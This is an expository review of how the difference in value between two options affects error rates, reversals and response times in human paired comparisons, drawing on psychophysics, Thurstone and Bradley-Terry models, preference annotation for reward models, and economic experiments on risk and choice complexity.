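# How Consistency and Response Time in Human Comparisons Depend on the Difference in Value

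## What is measured when people compare two options

In a paired comparison, a person looks at two options and picks the one that is better, heavier, louder or more of whatever the question asks about. Psychologists have used such comparisons for about a century to measure things that have no natural unit, such as the quality of a handwriting sample. Economists use them to study preferences, and AI developers now collect them in bulk to train robots and language models. The pattern is broadly similar in all these settings. As the two options get closer in value, people pick the worse one more often, contradict themselves more often and usually take longer to answer. The size of each effect varies a good deal between settings, and other factors, such as a long text to read or a badly worded question, can produce the same effects.

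Someone may like pretzels and crackers almost equally and like chocolate far more than either. This person would choose chocolate over crackers at once and make the same choice tomorrow, but would hesitate between pretzels and crackers and might well choose differently an hour later.

Li, Bainbridge and Bakkour (2022), in *Item memorability has no influence on value-based decisions*, built this contrast into an experiment. Their 44 participants rated 138 foods from 0 to 10. The researchers then paired each food with its neighbor in that participant's own ranking, which gave 69 close pairs, and made another 69 pairs from foods 68 places apart. Participants had three seconds to choose, and they answered faster when the ratings were further apart, by roughly 4% for each standard deviation of difference. This is a small effect, though the time limit may have reduced it. Participants also picked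 the higher-rated food more often as the difference grew, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had already excluded 12 people whose choices did not follow their ratings. That exclusion guaranteed the result for choices, but not the one for response time.

Consistency and response time depend on the **utility difference**, which is how much more one option is worth to the chooser than the other. It is zero when the person is indifferent. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from measures such as ratings or bids for each item. A **near-tie** is a comparison whose utility difference is small relative to the chooser's noise, meaning the moment-to-moment variation in how good each option seems. A 20-cent difference between two snacks may be a near-tie for someone whose valuations vary by a dollar, but an easy choice for someone whose valuations barely vary.

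### Errors, reversals and disagreements

People use "inconsistent" to mean at least three things, and an experiment by Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), reported in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, helps to distinguish two of them. Thirty people stated what they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to three dollars. Each person then made 210 choices between pairs of those snacks, and 60 of the pairs came up twice.

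An **error** is a choice of the worse option, judged either by an objective measure (calling the lighter of two weights the heavier) or by a utility that researchers estimated separately. For example, someone who bid $2.50 for pretzels and $1.00 for crackers makes an error by choosing the crackers. Researchers estimate the utility separately because one fitted to the same choices they are studying would make those choices look more orderly than they are. In the snack experiment, participants took the snack with the higher bid in only 64% of trials, so about a third of their choices were errors.

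Some of those apparent errors were not slips but came from the bids, which were an imperfect record of what people wanted by the time they chose. Zylberberg and colleagues also inferred values from each person's other choices, and for 26 of the 30 participants these values predicted choices better than the bids did. Any count of errors therefore depends on how value is measured.

A **reversal** occurs when a person sees the same pair again and chooses differently, such as pretzels on the 12th trial and crackers on the 150th. Reversals are convenient to measure because counting them doesn't require an estimate of utility. But a person can make more reversals than errors, or fewer. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two snacks will often reverse without making an error, since neither snack is worse. The bidder above might take the crackers both times, which makes two errors and no reversal.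 A low rate of reversals therefore shows that a person chooses consistently, but not that they choose the option they value more.

**Inter-annotator agreement** is how often different annotators (people who label data) give the same label to the same pair. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show how it can be low even when every annotator is consistent. Asked which of two chatbot responses is more "helpful", one annotator takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each could give the same answers next week, and each answer could be correct by that annotator's own standard, but agreement would still be poor. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the questions would not reveal why. Conversely, annotators who all reward a confident tone will agree with one another about a response that is factually wrong.

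### What a response time contains

**Response time** is the time from the display of a pair to the answer. It consists of **decision time**, spent weighing the options, and **non-decision time**, spent perceiving or reading the options beforehand and pressing the key afterwards.

The non-decision part of response time is short when people choose between pictures of snacks. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, model response time as the sum of a sensory delay, the decision time and a motor delay between settling on an option and pressing the key. They fix the sensory delay at 0.3 seconds for everyone and let the motor delay vary from trial to trial, but not with the difficulty of the choice. Under those assumptions, if people take longer on pairs close in value, the extra time is decision time.

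Response times are harder to interpret when the options are text. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant for images, but that for language it may depend on the text. An annotator who spends 90 seconds comparing two long responses might spend 80 of those seconds reading. If another pair takes 30 seconds, the obvious explanation is that its responses were shorter. Unless we account for length, we can learn little from the times about which pair was closer in value.

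### Two formulas for choice

The standard formulas start from an observation central to Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), that the same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. Thurstone concluded that the impression an item makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever item makes the stronger impression on each occasion. If A is typically a little better than B, A usually wins, but B occasionally wins because A makes a weaker impression than usual while B makes a stronger one. This happens less often when the typical values are further apart.

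To turn this into numbers, one has to pick a shape for the noise. The most common choice leads to the logistic formula, better known as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \frac{\text{utility difference}}{\text{noise}}$$

The utility difference *d* is the utility of A minus the utility of B, so a positive *d* means A is worth more. The table gives the chance of choosing A for several values of *d*. The last column uses a normal curve instead of the logistic one, rescaled by a factor of 1.7 so the two can be compared.

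| *d* | Chance of choosing A, logistic | Chance of choosing A, normal (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

At *d* = 0, people choose each option half the time. At *d* = 1, where the utility difference equals the noise, they still pick the worse option about 27% of the time. The probability of choosing the better option rises fastest near *d* = 0. It increases by 23 percentage points from *d* = 0 to 1, but by only 7 from 2 to 3. A small change in value therefore has a clear effect on choices between similar options, but barely any effect once one option wins nearly every time.

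*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In its original form, each player has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is that player's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Taking logarithms of the strengths gives the version above. One testable consequence is that odds multiply. If a person picks A over B three times for every time they pick B, and picks B over C at the same rate, the model predicts that they will pick A over C nine times for every time they pick C, or 90% of the time.

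Thurstone's own version uses normally distributed noise:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

The symbols μ are the typical values of the two items, σ is the spread of each one's fluctuations, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the ratio into a probability. The square root is the spread of the difference if the two items fluctuate independently. They may not, because, as Thurstone observed, a judge in a generous mood will see more merit in both handwriting samples at once. A shared shift like that cancels out of the comparison, so his full equation includes a correlation term. In the simplest case, where the fluctuations are independent and have equal spread, the better item wins 76% of the time when the typical values differ by one σ.

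The choice of formula hardly matters for most purposes. In the example with A, B and C, Thurstone's simplest case predicts 91% where the logistic formula predicts 90%. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar, and *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) lists near-identical estimates and easier computation among its reasons for using the logistic form. The curves differ for very unequal pairs. At *d* = 6, the logistic formula predicts an error about once in 400 choices, and the rescaled normal curve about once in 4,800. Because the two agree on near-ties, data from near-ties are poor evidence about which is right.

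### What choices alone leave open

Both formulas use the utility difference only after dividing it by the noise. If one person has a utility difference of 1 and noise of 1, and another has a difference of 2 and noise of 2, then *d* = 1 for both and each picks the better option 73% of the time, so even a million choices from each would not distinguish them. Similarly, if a person chooses A 88% of the time, we can infer that *d* is about 2, but not the utility difference or the noise separately. Thurstone stated that distances on his scale are in units of the standard deviation of the noise and that the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

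A high rate of errors or reversals on a pair may mean that the options are close in value or that the person is noisy (tired, distracted, or unsure what the question means). A single choice is even less informative, since it shows which option the person preferred but not how strongly. To separate value from noise, researchers need other data, such as ratings, bids or response times. Even then, the person's caution complicates the inference. Sawarni and colleagues model both choices and response times, and in their choice formula the utility difference appears only multiplied by a measure of caution. A careful chooser with a mild preference can therefore make the same choices as a hasty one with a strong preference.

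### Preference annotation and reward models

Preference annotation means collecting paired comparisons as training data for AI. For a language model, an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one, and each record holds the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. For a robot, as *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes, the annotator compares states or short segments from two different attempts at a task. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network that assigns each response or segment a score. They substitute the difference between two scores for *d* in the logistic formula and adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded choice, which is about 0.13 if that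 probability was 0.88 and about 2.13 if it was 0.12. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this procedure "logistic regression on reward differences". Developers then train the language model or robot to produce outputs that the finished reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as one component of the training that now follows a language model's initial training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

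The labels are judgments, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating them like the labels in a mathematical dataset. Instructions, cultural context and time pressure all affect them, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. The formula comes from Thurstone's law, which in its basic form applies to one observer who judges the same pair many times, whereas a reward model usually learns from many people's pooled labels. Thurstone extended the law to groups, and thought this was safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of the items.

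It is hard to tell from pooled labels whether that condition holds. Suppose 73% of annotators choose response A. All the annotators may have the same mild preference and the same noise, with *d* = 1, or 73% of them may always choose A while the other 27% always choose B. A reward model with a single score per response learns the same difference either way. Showing the pair to the same people again would separate the two cases, because annotators would often switch in the first case and never in the second.

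## The distance effect in perception and number comparison

When people judge which of two lines is longer or which of two digits is larger, they make fewer errors and respond faster as the difference between the two items grows. Psychologists have repeatedly found this **distance effect**. These judgments don't depend on taste, so the experimenter knows the right answer and the exact difference, and can count errors without first estimating a utility.

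### Shades of gray and lengths of line

Cattell (1902), in *The time of perception as a measure of differences in intensity*, wanted to measure sensations by timing them. People can't reliably say whether the step from white to gray looks as large as the step from gray to black, but an experimenter can measure how long they take to tell each pair apart. Cattell put two small squares side by side, and the observer responded with the hand on the side of the brighter one. Cattell and a second observer made 100 judgments of each pair. They needed 231 and 243 milliseconds to tell white from black, 282 and 283 to tell white from a gray that reflected half the light, and 311 and 317 when the gray reflected three quarters of it. The hardest of these pairs took about a third longer than the easiest. The proportional increase in decision time alone must have been larger, because each of these times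 also includes non-decision time.

Henmon (1906) reasoned in the same way in *The time of perception as a measure of differences in sensations*. He argued that two differences are equal as sensations if they take equally long to notice, and that a smaller difference should take longer. According to Link and Tindall's *Speed and accuracy in comparative judgments of line length*, he supported this with results showing that people judged pairs of lines faster as the difference in length grew.

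In 1939 Johnson showed people two lines at once and asked which was longer. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* (Chabris, Laibson and colleagues, 2008) reports that response time fell linearly with the logarithm of the difference in length. Each doubling of the difference therefore shortens response time by the same amount. Going from 1 to 2 millimeters helps as much as going from 10 to 20, so an extra millimeter has a much larger effect when the lines are nearly equal. The linear decline can't continue indefinitely, since response time can't fall below non-decision time.

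In Link and Tindall's 1971 experiment, four highly practiced students saw one line for a fifth of a second and, after a short blank, a second line, then pressed a key for "same" or "different". With no deadline, they were right 80% of the time when the unequal lines differed by 1 millimeter, and their correct answers took 515 milliseconds on average. At 4 millimeters, they were right 99% of the time and took 438 milliseconds. When they had to answer within 460 milliseconds, response time stayed at about 334 milliseconds whatever the difference, but accuracy still rose from 73% to 91% as the difference grew. Equal response times under a deadline are therefore poor evidence that the pairs were equally hard.

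### Absolute and relative difference

A difference of one unit is easier to notice between small things than between large ones. According to **Weber's law**, the smallest difference a person can detect is a constant fraction of the magnitude. If someone can only just tell 10 from 11, they can only just tell 100 from 110. The absolute difference between 100 and 101 is the same as between 10 and 11, but the relative difference is only a tenth as large.

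Suppose the noise in a person's impression is always 10% of the magnitude. For 10 against 11, the difference is 1 and the noise is about 1, so *d* = 1 and, by the logistic formula, the person picks the larger item 73% of the time. For 100 against 101, the difference is still 1 but the noise is about 10, so *d* = 0.1 and accuracy falls to 52%. For 100 against 110, *d* is 1 again and accuracy returns to 73%. Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, described the same regularity differently, by supposing that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If the noise on that scale is constant, accuracy depends only on the ratio between the two items.

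Cattell's times changed in the direction Weber's law predicts. He tested four pairs of grays that each differed by 25 percentage points of reflected light, and his own times fell from 311 milliseconds for the brightest pair to 274, 268 and 239 for the darkest. But the law isn't exact. It requires the typical error to be the same fraction of the brightness throughout. When Cattell and eight other people arranged 211 gray cards in order of brightness, their typical error was about a seventh of the brightness for the darkest cards and a sixteenth for the brightest. Cattell thought errors grow with the square root of the magnitude instead.

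### Paying people to pick the longer line

In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, Duffy and Smith (2023) paid participants according to the length of the lines they chose. Each of the 119 participants made 120 choices between two lines. In half the trials, each pixel above 120 was worth 10 cents, so pay ranged from nothing for the shortest line (120 pixels) to $20 for the longest (320 pixels). The other trials paid half as much. At the end, the researchers drew one trial at each rate and paid for it. Participants could see only one line at a time but could switch between the two as often as they liked, with no time limit.

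The participants picked the longer line more and more often as the difference in length grew. A person with perfect eyesight would have picked it every time, however small the difference. The table shows how often the participants picked the longer line at three of its lengths, with each percentage based on 238 choices.

| Difference in pixels | Longer line 160 | Longer line 240 | Longer line 320 |
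|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 66.4% | 63.9% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 10 | 89.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| 20 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| 40 | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |

At a difference of 1 pixel, about half a millimeter, participants were close to guessing. A 10-pixel difference was harder to see between longer lines, even though it was worth the same money. Weber's law accounts for this well. Differences of 10 pixels out of 160, 15 out of 240 and 20 out of 320 are all 6.25%, and participants were right 89.5%, 91.6% and 90.8% of the time, respectively.

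At the higher rate of pay, participants switched between the lines slightly more often but didn't pick the longer one any more often. They may have been trying harder at something that effort doesn't improve, or the extra money may have been too little to matter.

The choices were also consistent across pairs. Duffy and Smith looked at 56 sets of three lines and checked whether participants chose the longer line at least as often in the pair with the largest difference in length as in each of the other two pairs. This held in 54 sets. It also typically held in 54 sets for simulated participants whose errors came from random noise alone, so the two exceptions are probably due to chance.

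Because they had so many known differences, Duffy and Smith could also test whether the noise was normal or followed a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell curve with a longer tail on one side. If each line's impression has independent Gumbel noise, the difference between two impressions follows the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Gumbel noise fitted better in 17 of 18 versions of their model. When they simulated data with noise of a known shape, the same method identified that shape at least 92% of the time.

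This is weaker evidence for the logistic formula than it seems. In the simplest versions of the model, which treat all participants alike, Gumbel noise fit better than normal noise by about 50 points on a standard score of fit. In the best-fitting versions, which gave each participant their own sensitivity to length and their own bias toward the left or right, the advantage was 6 points or less, and in one version normal noise fit better by a point. If people all have normal noise but in different amounts, their pooled responses contain more extreme errors than a single normal curve predicts, and can therefore look logistic. The simulations couldn't detect this because all the simulated participants were identical.

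### Slow errors

Response times in the paid experiment followed the usual pattern, falling by about 1.3 seconds for every 10 pixels of extra difference between the lines. Wrong choices also took longer than right ones, partly because hard pairs produce both errors and delays. But after Duffy and Smith adjusted for the difference between the lines, the lines' length and each participant's usual speed, wrong choices were still slower by about a second on average.

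That average combines very different gaps from early and late in the experiment. In the first few trials, wrong choices took about 2.3 seconds longer than right ones. The gap then shrank by about 20 milliseconds per trial, which brings it to roughly zero by the end of the 120 trials. Participants also answered faster and made slightly more errors as they went on. Some of the gap may still be due to differences in difficulty that the adjustment missed. Duffy and Smith found signs of this when they analyzed the times in seconds, but not when they analyzed the logarithms of the times.

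Duffy and Smith (2020), in *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, had already found slow errors in a similar paid experiment, in which 112 people chose among two to six lines. In Link and Tindall's experiment, errors on the 1-millimeter pairs were also slower when there was no deadline, at 537 milliseconds against 515 for correct answers, but with the 460-millisecond deadline, errors were faster than correct answers. A slow answer is therefore a sign of a possible error only under some conditions. Models of how people accumulate evidence offer several explanations for this.

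### Why 6 against 5 takes longer than 9 against 2

People confuse two lines of nearly equal length because the lines look alike. Printed digits are easy to tell apart, and every adult knows which of two digits is larger. Yet Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, found that people take longer to choose the larger digit when the two are closer in value. The delay can't come from reading the digits, since a 5 is as legible beside a 6 as beside a 9.

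Moyer and Landauer considered several ways people might do the task. They might remember the answer for every pair, as they remember multiplication tables, but then there is no obvious reason for response time to fall steadily with distance, unless people happen to have practiced the distant pairs more. They might count the steps from one digit to the other, but counting from 2 to 9 takes longer than counting from 5 to 6, so response time would rise with distance instead of falling. The remaining possibility is that people compare digits much as they compare lengths.

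On this account, a digit calls up a rough sense of quantity, which varies from one occasion to the next in the way Thurstone described. The quantity for 6 is sometimes close to the one for 5, whereas the quantities for 9 and 2 hardly ever come close. People make few errors because they can keep comparing until they are sure, and near-ties therefore cost them time more than accuracy. (Whether this imprecision also affects choices between gambles is a separate question.)

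Moyer and Landauer described their response times with a formula that other researchers had used for physical quantities:

$$\text{response time} \propto \log \frac{L}{L - S}$$

*L* is the larger digit and *S* the smaller. With natural logarithms, the right-hand side is 0.25 for 9 against 2 and 1.79 for 6 against 5. The formula also predicts that people are slower with larger digits when the distance is the same, since the right-hand side is 0.69 for 2 against 1 and 2.20 for 9 against 8. Multiplying both numbers by ten leaves the result unchanged, as in Weber's law, so comparing 100 with 110 should take as long as comparing 10 with 11.

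In *The psychophysics of numerical comparison*, Dehaene (1989) showed 20 students a two-digit reference number, such as 55, followed by a second number up to 24 away, and asked whether the second was larger or smaller. Average response times closely followed the logarithm of the distance (correlation -0.95). From the slopes he reports, each doubling of the distance shortened responses by about 50 milliseconds. Errors followed distance less closely (correlation -0.56). The students evidently didn't look only at the tens digit. That digit is enough to show that both 61 and 69 are larger than 55, yet the units still affected response time, as they should if people compare whole quantities.

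Other results are hard to explain with the simplest version of this account. When people compare digits with a fixed 5, they take about as long for 3 as for 7, although the formula predicts a slower response for 7. The direction of the question also affects response time. In Dehaene's experiment, students took 105 milliseconds longer to judge that 65 is smaller than 75 than to judge that 75 is larger than 65. There was no such difference for 35 and 45. The distance is 10 in every case, so noise in the two quantities can't explain this without a further assumption.

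The main alternative explanation is that people first give each number a rough label, such as "small" or "large". The labels for 9 and 2 differ, so the person can answer immediately. But 8 and 9 are both "large", so the person has to make a finer distinction first. If the dividing line between labels shifts from trial to trial, closer digits will share a label more often, and average response time will fall gradually with distance. Labels also explain the effect of the question. Someone who has labeled two numbers "large" and "very large" can say at once which is larger, but has to translate the labels to say which is smaller.

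Dehaene kept the idea of continuous quantities and proposed that people judge numbers relative to reference points at both ends of the range. This would also make it matter whether people are asked for the larger or the smaller number. His finding about the units favors continuous quantities, since a person would need a great many labels to treat 61 and 69 differently when comparing them with 55. Labels explain more directly why people are slow to choose the smaller of two large numbers. We probably can't decide between the two accounts from response times alone, because in both, a quick, rough impression can settle distant pairs, while close pairs take more work.

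## Whether utility difference has the same effect on preferences

Utility can't be measured directly, so anyone who wants to test the effect of utility difference has to estimate it first. Researchers often infer it from the same choices whose consistency they want to explain, rather than asking for ratings or bids.

### How fitting can create an S-shaped curve

Each step of that method is reasonable, but together the steps are circular:

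1. Researchers infer utility from choices.
2. The inference needs a formula for noisy choice, such as the logistic formula.
3. The formula assumes that people choose each option half the time when the utility difference is zero, and choose the better one more often as the difference grows.
4. The researchers pick whichever utilities make the recorded choices most probable under the formula.

If they then plot the same choices against the estimated utility differences, they will tend to get a smooth S-shaped curve that passes through 50% at zero. This curve isn't independent evidence that people choose more consistently when more is at stake for them, because step 3 assumes this and step 4 adjusts the utilities to fit it.

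Suppose someone has no preferences among snacks and chooses between them by tossing a coin. If chocolate happens to win most of its tosses, we would estimate that it has a high utility, and the person's choices would look like those of someone who loves chocolate but occasionally picks something else. If the person tossed the coin again for the same pairs, we would expect chocolate to win only half the time.

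Mosteller and Nogee ran into this problem when they tried to measure the utility of money in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen played a version of poker dice with a dollar they received at the start of each session. They saw a hand and could refuse the gamble or try to beat it by rolling five dice. Winning paid between 2.5 cents and $5.07, and losing cost 5 cents. The experiment used real money partly because the economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis had criticized an earlier experiment by Thurstone for using imaginary stakes.

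Mosteller and Nogee set the utility of no money at 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents at −1. If a person is indifferent between playing and refusing when the chance of winning is *p*, then

$$p \cdot u(\text{prize}) - (1-p) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u(\text{prize}) = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For example, if someone is indifferent when the chance of winning is one in three, the prize has a utility of 2. Because people's answers vary, Mosteller and Nogee followed Thurstone and treated a person as indifferent to a gamble that they accepted half the time.

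Their graphs for individual participants suggest an S-shaped curve, with people accepting gambles more often as the utility difference between playing and refusing grew. But they chose which participants to show, and they acknowledged that the 50% acceptance rate at zero difference was "built into the expected utilities" by their method.

A more recent simulation shows how misleading such a curve can be. Before analyzing a betting experiment with 93 participants, researchers simulated 93 people who each decided 170 times, at random, whether to bet. They estimated each simulated person's utility function from all 170 choices and plotted the choices against the resulting utility differences. The plot showed a smooth S-shaped curve, although the choices had nothing to do with the options. When they instead estimated utility from the even-numbered choices and plotted only the odd-numbered ones,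 and vice versa, the curve disappeared.

This second procedure is **out-of-sample testing**, which means estimating utility from one set of choices and testing it on another. Random quirks in one half don't recur in the other, so a pattern that still holds in the other half reflects something stable about the person.

### A betting experiment

The real experiment used a red deck and a black deck, each with ten cards numbered 1 to 10. In each of 170 rounds, participants saw one red card, two black cards and a prize, and decided whether to pay 10 cents to bet that the next black card would be higher than the red one. In one example, the red card is an 8, the black cards are a 2 and a 4, and the prize is 24 cents. Only the 9 and the 10 of the eight remaining black cards can win, so the chance of winning is one in four. The bet would be fair with a prize of 40 cents, but with 24 cents it loses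 4 cents on average.

Prizes ranged from 50% below the fair amount to 50% above it, and every round counted toward a participant's pay. Ninety-six university students took part, but three couldn't understand the task, which left 93 for the analysis.

No decision was right for everyone, because a person who dislikes risk may sensibly refuse a bet that makes money on average. The researchers therefore estimated each participant's attitude to risk from the odd-numbered rounds and used it to calculate the utility difference between betting and passing in the even-numbered rounds, and vice versa. They counted a choice as an error if the participant chose the option with the lower estimated utility.

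Participants made errors in 27.3% of rounds on average, with individual rates from 10% to 44%. The error rate was close to half when the utility difference was near zero and fell gradually to almost zero as the difference became very large. Response time averaged about two seconds. It was longest at indifference and fell as the utility difference grew in either direction. The findings held when the researchers used a different utility function or a different model of the noise. Random choices produce no curve under the same procedure, so the fitting can't explain these results. The error rate is less certain because some apparent errors may come from the utility estimates, as with the snack bids.

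### Why expected value predicted less

The researchers compared the utility difference with two other possible measures of difficulty. One was the difference in expected value, the average amount of money that betting gains or loses. This also predicted errors, but more weakly. A 1% increase in the utility difference raised the chance of a correct choice by 0.18% on average, compared with 0.12% for the difference in expected value. The difference in expected value had no clear relation to response time.

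This makes sense if people differ in how much they dislike risk. Suppose a cautious participant needs a prize of 52 cents before a one-in-four bet is worth taking. At 40 cents, betting and passing have the same expected value, but this person can pass without much thought. The person hesitates at 52 cents, where betting earns 3 cents more on average than passing. Using expected value therefore misplaces the near-tie by an amount that varies between participants, so averaging over them blurs the peak in response time. The researchers estimated that all but three participants were averse to risk.

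The other measure was the distance between the numbers on the cards. If the red card is an 8, a black 2 and a black 7 are both losing cards, and drawing either leaves the same chance of winning. But 7 is closer to 8, and people compare close digits more slowly, so participants might have hesitated more over the 7. Number distance had no reliable effect on errors once the researchers accounted for the utility difference, but participants did answer slightly faster when the numbers were further apart.

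It's less clear that risk aversion fully explains the advantage of utility over expected value. The estimate for each participant would also reflect other stable habits, such as enjoying a bet for its own sake. Splitting the rounds into odd and even wouldn't reveal this, because a stable habit appears in both halves.

### Response times as a separate check

Response times are another way to avoid the circularity. The formula in step 3 doesn't include time, so if people are slowest when their choices imply indifference, that pattern didn't come from fitting the formula to those choices. However, *Response Time and Utility* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) points out that people might instead decide close calls quickly because a mistake would matter little.

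Most of the evidence suggests that people also take longer to state a preference when the options are close in value. In 1937 the psychologist John Dashiell reported that people made aesthetic judgments more slowly when they liked the two items about equally. In *Dynamics of choice during estimation of subjective value* (Robles-Sotelo, Roberts and Sanabria, 2011), 77 people saw every pairing of 19 pictures of body wash, and response time fell exponentially with the distance between the two pictures in the person's ranking. People also answered faster the more often they had seen a picture, so a fast answer late in the session may reflect practice. A ranking is also a crude measure of utility, since someone's two favorites may be much further apart in value than the pictures in ninth and tenth place.

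Chabris and colleagues studied choices between money now and money later. Their 712 participants, in three separate samples, answered 27 questions such as whether they would prefer $54 today or $55 in 117 days. Each had a one-in-six chance of receiving what they had chosen in one of the questions. The researchers assumed that people value a delayed reward as

$$\text{value today} = \frac{\text{amount}}{1 + \alpha \times \text{days of delay}}$$

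where a higher α means less patience. If α is 0.01, $55 in 117 days is worth about $25 today, so taking the $54 is easy. The researchers estimated α from the choices and calculated how close each question was to indifference. This explained between 50% and 61% of the variation in average response time across questions, depending on the sample, after they adjusted for practice.

They also did the reverse, estimating α from response times alone by assuming that people are slowest near indifference. These estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the estimates from choices, but across only three samples. When they split each sample by the size of the reward, the correlation across the nine pairs was 0.82. For noise, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was −0.66 across the three samples. So response times gave a reasonable idea of how patient each group was, but not of how noisily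 it chose.

Chabris and colleagues assumed the same α for everyone in a sample, because the response times were too noisy to estimate it for each person. Two options that are nearly tied under the shared α may therefore be an easy choice for many people in the sample. Echenique and Saito note that the study also assumed a specific discount formula and utility proportional to money.

Echenique and Saito's own approach avoids such assumptions. They derived conditions that a person's choices and response times must meet if response time falls with utility difference, whatever the utilities are. For example, someone who chooses chocolate over crackers and crackers over pretzels should choose chocolate over pretzels faster than they make either other choice, because the utility difference between chocolate and pretzels is the sum of the other two differences. One can check this without estimating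 any utilities. However, the conditions require the person to make the same choice in the same time on every occasion. Noise alone would often make real data violate them, and Echenique and Saito leave random choice to future work.

### Equal utility differences, unequal difficulty

Factors other than utility difference can also make a choice hard. Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* that people choose less consistently when each option has large advantages over the other. In one of their examples, three options have three features each, and a point on any feature is worth the same, so an option's utility is the sum of its points.

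| Option | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 9 | 26 |
| B | 3 | 14 | 9 | 26 |
| C | 3 | 15 | 5 | 23 |

A and B are each worth 3 points more than C. To compare A with C, a person has to weigh gains of 7 and 4 points against a loss of 8. To compare B with C, they can ignore the first feature and weigh a gain of 4 against a loss of 1. Most people would probably find the second comparison easier.

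Shubatt and Yang measure how easy a comparison is by dividing the utility difference by the sum of the differences on each feature, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{A and C: } \frac{3}{7+8+4} \approx 0.16 \qquad\qquad \text{B and C: } \frac{3}{0+1+4} = 0.6$$

The ratio is at its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every feature, leaving nothing to trade off. With the parameters Shubatt and Yang use in their simulations, a person would choose A over C 54% of the time and B over C 68% of the time. A logistic formula with the same noise for every pair would predict the same rate for both pairs. One way to reconcile these predictions is to let the noise depend on the pair. A difference of 3 points may then be a near-tie for A and C but a clearer choice for B and C.

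To test this, Shubatt and Yang asked people to choose phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and paid them according to the money they saved. The researchers therefore knew each plan's exact value without having to estimate anyone's preferences. Participants changed their answer to a repeated question about 5% of the time when the ratio was near 1, and more than four times as often when it was lowest. Adjusting for the difference in value didn't change this relationship. For lotteries, inconsistency rose from 16% to nearly 30%, and for payments at different dates it rose about fourfold from 5%. The researchers had to estimate the value differences in those two cases, so their adjustment is less reliable there.

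Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, give examples from real choices between a lottery and a sure amount:

| Lottery | Sure amount | Advantage of sure amount on average | Chose the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% chance of $18, 1% chance of $33 | $25 | $6.85 | 9% |
| 75% chance of $8, 25% chance of $52 | $26 | $7.00 | 42% |

The sure amount is better by about $7 in both cases. But the lottery in the top row is practically the same as $18, which is obviously less than $25. The lottery below it pays either $18 less than the sure amount or $26 more. Weighted by their probabilities, these gaps average $20, of which $7 is the difference in expected value. Enke and Shubatt call the other $13 **excess dissimilarity**. The excess dissimilarity in the top row is 16 cents.

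They chose these examples to illustrate their point, and a difference in expected value isn't quite a utility difference. Still, risk aversion can't easily explain the result, since it should make people avoid the more variable lottery, but far more of them took it.

They also paid 1,148 people to identify which lottery had the higher average payout, a question with a right answer. Excess dissimilarity explained more than three times as much of the predictable variation in errors as closeness in expected value did. They then combined excess dissimilarity with other features, such as the number of possible payouts, into an index of complexity, and applied the index to 10,423 choice problems from an earlier experiment in which people answered each problem five times in a row. The index explained 30% of the variation between problems in how many people changed their answer at least once. The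 difference in expected value explained 2%, and the difference in estimated utility 3%.

The 3% probably understates the importance of utility difference. Enke and Shubatt estimated a single utility difference for each problem, although people vary in their attitude to risk, and in the card-betting experiment a measure that ignored this variation was a poor predictor. But this probably isn't the full explanation, because dissimilarity was also the better predictor when people had to identify the higher average payout, a task in which personal taste was irrelevant.

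There is less agreement about what makes a choice difficult. *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* and *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* both attribute the difficulty to differences between the options, whereas *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) measures how far a single lottery is from a sure payment. A lottery that pays $0 or $100 with equal chances is far from a sure payment, and so is one that pays $5 or $105. Yet choosing between them is easy, because both payouts are $5 higher in the second lottery. Differences between the options therefore seem more useful for predicting inconsistent choices than the complexity of each option alone.

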